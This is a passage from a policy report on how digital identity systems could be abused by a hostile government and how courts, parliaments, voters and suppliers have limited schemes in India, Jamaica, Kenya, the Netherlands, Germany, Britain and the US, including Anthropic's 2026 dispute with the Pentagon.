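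Past uses of a credential would stay hidden even after a hostile government took over, which is a stronger guarantee than the other designs offer. Future uses would be less safe, since the new government could replace the wallet app or order shops to ask for names. Phones also reveal their network addresses when people use credentials online.

The main obstacles are now phone hardware and EU rules rather than speed. Bormann and Lehmann estimate that the simplest proofs take about a hundredth of a second, but the secure chips in today's phones support only one older kind of signature. Proofs that work with those chips take about 0.4 seconds, and one version requires no change to how states sign credentials. The EU also requires approved, standardised cryptography for official identities, and the standards for these proofs are not finished. Bormann and Lehmann say the regulation sets a goal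 that engineers can't reach with the methods the technical framework prescribes. Two versions are under consideration for a second generation of the EU wallet.

Revocation is less mature. Google and Microsoft have both built systems that create such proofs from existing types of credential, but as of October 2025 neither could yet hide the check for whether a credential has been revoked, according to eid-privacy.

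Anonymity also can't protect people where the law requires them to give their name. Banks must identify their customers, and Pakistan links every SIM card to a person. Such records would be among the most useful for finding an opponent. Bormann and Lehmann expect anonymity to bring the greatest benefit in age checks, which matter much less to a ruler.

More services could work without names than currently do. A ration shop, for example, needs to know only that a woman is entitled to grain and has not already collected this month's share. Her digital wallet could prove her entitlement and produce a pseudonym that is the same at every ration shop but different everywhere else. The shops could then detect a second visit without the state having a list of where she collects her food.

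### "No Phone Home"

In June 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and dozens of other organisations and experts signed a statement called "No Phone Home". An identity system phones home if it sends the issuer a message when someone uses a credential. The international standard for mobile driving licences includes this as an option, letting a verifier fetch the data from the issuer's server instead of the phone. The signatories want governments to choose systems that cannot phone home. They object even to systems where the feature is switched off, because a later government could switch it on.

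The demand that credentials not contact the issuer each time they are used is sound, but a system can meet it and still allow tracing. If the credentials carry ordinary signatures, a shop can send its records to the state a month later, and the state can match the signatures to the people it issued them to. Only anonymous credentials prevent this matching.

The EFF, an American digital rights group, goes further and opposes every national identity scheme, "no matter how decentralized it may purport to be", arguing that a government that issues identities from a central database already has too much power over the people in it. This is a strong objection to all five designs, but opposing every scheme does little for people who cannot open a bank account because they have no documents.

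### What a hostile operator could still do

The table assumes that the operator has turned hostile and that other government bodies obey it.

| Design | See each use | Join records | Search by face | Refuse service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar with virtual IDs, tokens and locks | Yes | Yes | Yes, from its own photographs | Yes |
| Austria's sector-specific identifiers | Yes, for logins through a central service | Yes, with the secret key | Yes, if it obtains document photographs | Yes |
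| Estonia's X-Road | Yes, by collecting agencies' logs | Yes, with the shared code | Yes, if it obtains document photographs | Yes |
| EU and Swiss wallets with single-use batches | Only if verifiers hand over records | Only if verifiers hand over records | Yes, if it obtains document photographs | Yes |
| Anonymous credentials | No, unless people give their names | Not from the proofs | Yes, if it obtains document photographs | Yes |

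Designs lower in the table do better in the first two columns but barely differ in the other two. Face search depends on who keeps the photographs, which none of these designs determines. In every design, someone decides who gets a credential and whether it remains valid. Blockchain Commons (2025), a group that promotes user-controlled identity, pointed out to the designers of Switzerland's e-ID that the government controls its issuing, revocation and infrastructure.

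Even with a very private wallet, a government could therefore still do what NADRA does when it blocks a card. It would add the credential's serial number to the list of cancelled credentials, and every shop, bank and office would turn the holder away. If credentials come in batches or expire after a few weeks, the government might not need the list, because officials can stop renewing them. Issuing credentials in batches makes it harder for shops to track people, but it also makes people more dependent on the state.

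Hiding people's activities indirectly limits whom a government can cut off. It can't cut off everyone who bought a train ticket to a protest if it doesn't know who they are. But it can still cut off anyone it knows by name, including opposition leaders, journalists and judges, whom it would probably want to target first.

An operator could also issue a false credential. Mayrhofer and colleagues designed their system on the assumption that issuers and verifiers would share data to track people, but they still had to trust issuers not to give one person's identity to someone else. A hostile security service could use such a credential to sign documents or open accounts in an opponent's name.

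The self-created credentials that Naghmouchi and colleagues favour would weaken the state's power over identities only a little. They work for claims such as club membership, but a bank won't accept a customer's own word for their name. Several competing issuers would be more practical, since someone rejected by one could try another. Britain's Verify system relied on private companies in this way. When the largest, Experian, withdrew, about two million users had to register again, but they could do so with another company. A hostile government could still order every issuer to refuse the same person.

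Cryptography could still make refusal harder to abuse. The eid-privacy project describes a method in which several bodies must cooperate before anyone can unmask a user, so that a consumer protection agency could object if the government asked too often. Revoking a credential could likewise require both a court and an ombudsman, each holding part of the key. That would slow a government down, but only until it controlled those bodies too. The simplest protection is a right to use a paper document at offices as well, which would make a cancelled credential much less damaging. The EFF asks for such a right, and Estonia's state information system authority, RIA, says that people will be able to keep using other forms of identity alongside the EU wallet.

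### Duplicate enrolment and the central biometric store

Defenders of central registers reply, with good reason, that a wallet can prove that the state issued a credential but not that its holder has only one. Checking for duplicates requires a store of everyone's biometrics. If the operator skips this check, welfare fraud may become easier, and anonymous credentials could make it harder to trace.

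How far this justifies a permanent store depends on the country. Germany issues identity cards without a national biometric database, which its law forbids. It can rely on birth certificates and local population registers, which make it hard to invent a second identity. In India in 2009, many adults had no birth certificate, and officials had no other reliable way to tell whether a new applicant was already registered. The case for a central store was much stronger in India, though it should weaken as more Indians grow up with registered births.

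A country that needs to check for duplicate enrolments can still keep less data than UIDAI does. The comparison uses templates, so the operator could delete the raw images after issuing a number, though it would have to re-enrol people if it changed its matching software. A separate body could hold the templates and tell the operator only whether an applicant was already enrolled. Engineers can also split each template between several organisations so that none of them can run a search alone. World, a private project that scans people's irises to prove that they are human, already does this. A government could still force organisations within its reach to cooperate, so at least one would have to be in another country, and few states would accept that for their national register.

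## Laws, courts and voters as limits on identity systems

A government can order engineers to remove a technical safeguard unless someone outside the government can stop the order. Judges, parliaments, voters and suppliers have all tried to limit governments in this way. How well a limit works depends on what it forbids, whether officials obey it, and whether a later law, rule or programme brings back what it forbade.

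### India's 2018 Aadhaar judgment

K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, began the main challenge to Aadhaar in India's Supreme Court in 2012. The Court ordered in September 2013 that nobody should suffer for lacking an Aadhaar number. In August 2015 it limited Aadhaar to food and fuel subsidies, though it soon allowed more uses. Officials kept adding others anyway, and by the time the final hearings began in January 2018, Aadhaar had spread to SIM cards and bank accounts, according to Privacy International's *Initial analysis of Indian Supreme Court decision on Aadhaar*. Well over a billion people had numbers by then, so the judges were ruling on a system that much of the country already relied on.

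The hearings took 38 days, as Grey (2018), in *SC upholds Aadhaar’s Constitutional Validity, but partially addresses Privacy Concerns*, reports. On 26 September 2018 the Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one but cut back parts of the law. LiveLaw, Supreme Today and Firstpost (2018) list the main results:

| Subject | What the majority decided |
|---|---|
| Welfare | Governments may require Aadhaar for subsidies, benefits and services paid for from the central government's main fund |
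| Income tax | Taxpayers must link Aadhaar to their tax number |
| Schools | No school may require it for admission |
| Private companies | Companies may not use Aadhaar to identify people under section 57 of the Act |
| Authentication records | UIDAI may keep them for six months instead of five years |
| Disclosure ordered by a judge | The person concerned must have a chance to object |
| Disclosure for national security | Section 33(2) is void, but Parliament may pass a stricter version |
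| Complaints | Individuals, and not only UIDAI, may start a case about a breach of the Act |

The Court also ended compulsory linking to bank accounts and mobile phones. Under the old wording of section 57, quoted by BloombergQuint, a company needed only a contract to use Aadhaar to establish someone's identity. Section 33(2) had let a joint secretary, a fairly senior civil servant, authorise the release of someone's records in the interest of national security. Justice A. K. Sikri, who wrote the main opinion, called this "arbitrary" and wanted a judicial warrant, according to The Wire's *Supreme Court Upholds Validity of Aadhaar*.

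On surveillance, the majority mostly accepted UIDAI's account of its own system. It reasoned that UIDAI collects little, doesn't know why anyone authenticates, and so could not easily build a profile of a person. UIDAI's log can reveal much more than the majority assumed. The judges told UIDAI to stop keeping "metadata" about transactions, but left the term unclear. The Wire took it to cover everything in an authentication record, which would leave almost nothing to log.

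Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, the lone dissenter, would have struck down the whole Act, partly because of how it had passed. The government, which had no majority in the upper house of parliament, had labelled it a money bill, a category for taxing and spending that the upper house cannot block. Chandrachud called this a fraud on the constitution. He also thought that a single number in many databases would let the state link them to build profiles of people, that UIDAI could not be trusted to police itself, and that nobody's right to food should depend on the odds of a fingerprint matching.

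His unusually strict proposed remedy would have required officials to stop using the data at once, and to destroy it if Parliament did not pass a proper law within a year. The Court later dismissed petitions to review the majority's judgment, according to the Supreme Court Observer. In 2019, however, another five-judge bench doubted the judgment's reasoning on money bills and referred that question to a larger bench.

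### What Parliament and ministers restored

An emergency decree in March 2019, which Parliament turned into an Act that July, deleted section 57 but let banks and telephone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed. These companies also had to accept other documents. The same Act restored the national-security exception but required the order to come from a secretary, the top civil servant in a ministry. The Court had suggested requiring a more senior officer and involving a judge, and Parliament adopted only the first suggestion. The committee that reviews these orders consists of three other top officials, all of whom answer to the government.

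In January 2025 the electronics ministry widened private use further, and the number of companies that can query the register is growing again. New rules let a company in almost any field, such as travel, health care or online shopping, apply to use Aadhaar authentication to promote "ease of living" or better access to services. A ministry has to support the application and the customer has to consent. Critics saw this as a revival of section 57. The government can fairly reply that the Court had objected to companies using Aadhaar on the basis of a contract alone, and that they now need a legal basis, official approval and consent.

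Other parts of the judgment have lasted better, though people often have to sue to enforce them. In 2022 and 2023 the Delhi government told poor families to supply an Aadhaar number when they applied for reserved places at private schools. The Delhi High Court suspended the requirement, relying on the 2018 judgment. In October 2026 the same court suspended an order that would have required the city's public prosecutors to record their attendance with Aadhaar, as Jha reports in *Delhi High Court stays order making Aadhaar biometric attendance mandatory*.

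In 2021 UIDAI wrote a six-month limit on keeping authentication records into its regulations. Outsiders can't easily check whether it deletes the records on time, and the state auditor's findings about its archives give little reason for confidence. The limit also covers only UIDAI's own log. The agencies that request the checks may keep their records for two years and then archive them for another five, so a determined government could rebuild much of a person's history from those records.

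India's general privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, does little to fill these gaps. It lets the central government exempt any state body it names, on grounds that include national security and public order. To provide benefits, state bodies can also reuse data they already hold without asking people for consent again. The government appoints the board that enforces the law.

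The Delhi High Court has been quicker to restrain companies. On 27 November 2026 Justice Jasmeet Singh barred the lender Bajaj Finance and two related firms from using AI cameras to capture the faces of everyone who walked into their branches and dealers' shops (Jha, in *Delhi High Court bars Bajaj Finance from using AI-facial recognition cameras*). He said matching faces with Aadhaar-sourced data to profile customers raised a serious privacy question. The firms can still use face recognition to verify a customer's identity, but they can't share the data, even within their own group. The question of whether regulators should forbid such cameras went to another bench.

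The order in the lender's case does not bind the Delhi Police, who did something similar when they used facial recognition on a crowd of protesters a few months earlier. Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that the petition against the police also asks the Supreme Court to make private vendors delete the biometric data they collected. The police case matters far more than the lender's to anyone worried about the entrenchment of state power.

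### Jamaica and Kenya

In 2017 Jamaica's parliament passed an identity law that required everyone ordinarily resident in the country to enrol, give biometrics and receive a lifelong number. Refusing was a crime punishable by a fine. Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, sued. In April 2019 three judges of the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the entire Act.

Chief Justice Bryan Sykes drew heavily on the dissent that Chandrachud, alone among five judges, had written in Delhi about six months earlier. Under Jamaica's constitution, the state had to show that such an intrusion was justified in a free and democratic society. Sykes found that the state had not explained why it needed everyone's biometrics or why it had to compel people to give them. The other two judges in Kingston agreed.

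The government obeyed and wrote a new law, which parliament passed in 2021. The state still gets a national register, but it collects fewer kinds of biometrics, and enrolment is now voluntary, so people can refuse without committing a crime. Whether enrolment stays voluntary in practice will depend on how many banks and offices require the card. Cooking-gas customers in India have found that a legally voluntary identity can become hard to live without.

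In Kenya, officials moved faster than the courts. A 2018 amendment, part of a bill that changed many unrelated laws, created a central register and let officials collect people's DNA and the GPS coordinates of their homes. The government called each person's number a Huduma Namba ("service number") and registered more than 35 million people in the spring of 2019, several months before Kenya had a data protection law. Global Voices' *Digital ID systems in Africa* quotes a European policy centre's finding that African governments have mostly built biometric databases before passing laws to govern them.

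The Nubian Rights Forum and two human rights bodies challenged the scheme. The Forum represents a minority whose members often struggle to get identity papers. In January 2020 the High Court banned the collection of DNA and GPS data and allowed the rest to go ahead on condition that the government first adopt comprehensive rules. The government issued some rules and began distributing cards that November. In October 2021 another judge, Jairus Ngaah, cancelled the distribution because officials had not first carried out the privacy risk assessment that the new data protection law required.

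William Ruto dropped the Huduma Namba after winning the presidency in 2022, so the election did as much as the judges to end the first version of the scheme. A year later his government announced the Maisha Namba, which gives each person a number at birth and comes with a new card, a digital ID and a master population register. Judges suspended this scheme in December 2023 and again in July 2024, but let it resume each time. The court rulings delayed the register and improved its paperwork, and the ban on DNA and GPS data appears to have held.

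### The Netherlands and Germany

SyRI, the Dutch software for finding possible welfare fraud, could combine 17 categories of data, including tax, benefits, housing and debt records. Officials used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The government would not reveal how the software scored people, so neither the judges nor the people it flagged could check it.

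The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But the judges had accepted that the government could use new technology against fraud, and had objected mainly to SyRI's secrecy and weak safeguards. A later law, in force since March 2025, lets several partnerships of police, tax offices, councils and other bodies pool and analyse data to fight fraud and organised crime. Opponents call it "Super SyRI". It covers different work from SyRI and contains more safeguards, but it also allows joint analysis of records from many agencies, the practice that had alarmed the plaintiffs.

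The SyRI ruling also did not address a worse failure at the Dutch tax authority, which had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using different risk-scoring software. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but voters returned the same coalition parties to office two months later.

Germany has the oldest of these limits. The West German government planned a census for 1983 and wanted to let local offices use the answers to correct their population registers. After a boycott campaign, the Federal Constitutional Court postponed the census and, in December 1983, struck down the provision allowing this use. The judges created a right to "informational self-determination", which is people's general right to decide who may use their data and for what.

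The judges' reasoning comes close to the argument about entrenchment. They wrote that people who don't know what the state records about them may try not to stand out. They also wrote that people may stay away from a protest if they expect the authorities to record their attendance, which harms democracy as well as the individual. The judges warned that a single identifying number for all registers would be a decisive step towards cataloguing citizens' whole personalities. A committee of the West German parliament had already rejected such a number in 1976.

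The government obeyed and held a redesigned census in 1987, and for decades German agencies had no common ID number for residents. In 2008 the tax authorities began giving every resident a permanent number, for tax purposes only. In 2021 parliament passed a law extending this number to about 50 other registers, such as those for vehicles, pensions and residence, so that people don't have to keep giving offices the same documents.

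Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, thought the law was unconstitutional and preferred Austria's system, which gives each person a different number for each sector. The government considered that too slow and expensive and added other protections instead. Agencies in different sectors must exchange data through intermediaries, and an online "data cockpit" will let people see the exchanges. The Constitutional Court has not ruled on the law. It could find these protections sufficient, because the 1983 judges were worried about complete profiles, not every shared number. But the tax number went from one purpose to dozens in 13 years, and a later parliament could repeal the safeguards.

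### Two British schemes that voters and politicians stopped

In Britain, a change of government ended the national identity scheme. A 2006 law had created a National Identity Register and an identity card. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats both promised to scrap them, and did so within a year of forming a coalition in 2010. Only about 15,000 people had bought a card. The repeal law cancelled the cards and ordered officials to destroy the register, and in February 2011 they shredded some 500 hard drives.

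The physical destruction meant that a later government could not revive the scheme by changing the law alone. It would have to start again and persuade people to re-enrol. Even after the repeal, foreign residents, who could not vote on the matter, still had to give fingerprints for a biometric permit.

In September 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer revived plans for a national ID, saying that nobody would be able to work in the United Kingdom without a digital ID, as the EFF recounts. Ministers later explained that the requirement meant new right-to-work checks and would not apply to pensioners or students. Under the plan, everyone starting a job would need a digital ID by 2029, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The government also hoped to connect public services better through "a consistent way to know who people are" (UK government's *Digital ID*). Nearly three million people signed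 a petition against the plan, the second-largest on parliament's website, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026).

In January 2026 Starmer dropped the plan to make the digital ID compulsory. In July his successor, Andy Burnham, dropped the whole scheme before taking office. By then a cross-party committee had called it a "fiasco", according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026). Burnham had been the junior minister responsible for identity cards in the 2000s.

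Besides facing the petition, the plan was badly made. Two analysts at the Institute for Government, a think tank, describe a policy that Starmer's office developed in secret, left out of the party's manifesto and never funded (Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*). Nobody explained why employers who ignored paper documents would check digital ones. A popular, well-funded scheme might have survived the same petition.

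Much of the digital identity infrastructure also remains. PoliticsHome's *Confusion in Whitehall over Burnham plan to scrap digital ID* reports that the new government is keeping GOV.UK One Login, a single account for public services, and the government's digital wallet, with a digital driving licence to follow. Right-to-work checks will still become digital, but certified private companies will carry them out. *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (Burt, 2026) reports that this change was close to becoming mandatory in September. Spreading the checks across several companies should leave the state with less information about each check.

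British police can still request facial recognition searches of passport and immigration photographs. These searches don't depend on either of the cancelled schemes, so the cancellations didn't stop them. Millions of people join campaigns against identity cards because everyone would have to carry one, but far fewer campaign against a new type of search introduced quietly on an existing database.

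### A supplier refuses

A government that depends on a company's AI may also need the company's consent to how it uses that AI. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute over this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute was partly about whether the government could use AI to join scattered records on its own residents, which can serve many of the same purposes as an identity register.

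American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

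At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise the department would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported lawful foreign intelligence work and accepted that the department makes military decisions, but he argued that the law on domestic surveillance had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, he wrote, and AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into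 a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal (Newsday). The department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" and would not let a company set limits, according to AP. If both sides meant what they said, the department could have accepted Anthropic's limit on surveillance without giving up anything it wanted, so they probably disagreed about what "lawful" allows. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups argued that agencies already collect Americans' data in bulk without breaking any law, partly by buying it (MLex (2026)). If that is right, a promise to obey the law would still allow most of what Amodei was worried about.

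The government also appealed to democracy. Todd Blanche, of the Justice Department, said that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier can decline the government's business but should not keep a "private veto" once it is part of military systems. The worry is reasonable, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company able to refuse surveillance for good reasons could refuse other lawful orders for bad ones. But Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. By the time the case reached court, the main issue was whether the government could punish the company as well as stop buying from it.

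On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company (Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*). In early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The courts reached different results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one of the labels. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and noted that officials had kept negotiating with a company they called a danger. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also sided with the government over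 SAVE, wrote that the department could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

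The refusal was a weak limit on surveillance even before the government retaliated. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor block uses its restrictions prohibited. The department also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Similarly, in 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon paused police use of its software, but other companies, including NEC, went on selling such systems.

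Anthropic's refusal made the demand public and encouraged others to object, including employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity. For a few years, while only a handful of companies make the best models, a joint refusal could seriously hamper a government. That leverage will shrink as capable models with downloadable weights spread, since no supplier can withdraw those. It will shrink faster if a company that refuses one contract can lose its business with every other contractor. In July 2026, Congress was considering a remedy, a clause in the annual defence bill that would stop the government from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms (*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026)).

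### Which limits lasted

The court rulings and repeals had mixed outcomes. A single judgment often appears under more than one outcome because its parts had different results.

| Limit | Did officials obey? | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2010: no identity card or register | Yes, they destroyed the register | A new scheme collapsed in 2026 | Lasted |
| Jamaica, 2019: no compulsory enrolment | Yes | A 2021 law set up a voluntary scheme | Lasted |
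| Kenya, 2020: no DNA or GPS data | Apparently | No known attempt to revive it | Lasted |
| India, 2018: no Aadhaar requirement for school places | Not always | A court enforced it in 2023 | Lasted, with lawsuits |
| Germany, 1983: no use of census answers to correct local registers | Yes | A 2021 law gave many registers a common number | Rule lasted, wider principle weakened |
| Netherlands, 2020: no SyRI | Yes | A 2025 law allows other joint data analysis | Partly replaced |
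| Kenya, 2020–21: no cards without rules and a privacy assessment | Partly | A successor scheme began in 2023 | Delayed |
| India, 2018: no use by companies under section 57 | Mostly | New laws and rules in 2019 and 2025 | Mostly reversed |
| India, 2018: no national-security disclosure on a joint secretary's order | Unknown | A 2019 law restored it without a judge | Mostly reversed |
| India, 2018: no authentication records beyond six months | Unknown | UIDAI adopted the rule | Unverified |
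| US, 2026: no expanded SAVE | Yes, at first | The Supreme Court suspended the ruling | Suspended |

The limits that lasted were mostly simple enough for an ordinary person to notice a breach. People know when an official orders them to enrol or give a DNA sample, and they can find a lawyer, but they don't notice when a log is kept past a six-month limit. Tariq Malik, NADRA's former head, has proposed two rules whose breach people would also notice: an offline alternative for those who can't use the digital system, and judicial oversight whenever the state shuts off identity credentials (Biometric Update).

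Timing also seems to matter. Britain and Jamaica stopped their schemes before most people had enrolled, so few offices depended on them and there was little to dismantle. India's register already held more than a billion people when judges ruled on it, and they ordered only minor changes. It also helps if a limit prevents the state from holding the data at all, because a ban on one use of existing data needs constant enforcement. In Pakistan, NADRA kept blocking cards after the Islamabad High Court ruled that it had no power to do so.

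Rulings that objected to a missing law, a missing assessment or too junior an official were the easiest to get round, because the government could fix the defect and carry on. Such rulings improve a register more than they limit it, which is not always a bad outcome. Kenya's and Jamaica's second schemes are better than their first, and courts in a democracy should normally leave elected governments room to try again.

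Eleven limits in seven countries are too few to separate these explanations. The schemes that courts or voters stopped early may also have been the least popular or the worst designed, as the second British one probably was. All seven countries held competitive elections throughout, and their governments usually obeyed their courts. None of these limits has yet been tested against a ruler who was willing to ignore the courts and could no longer be voted out.
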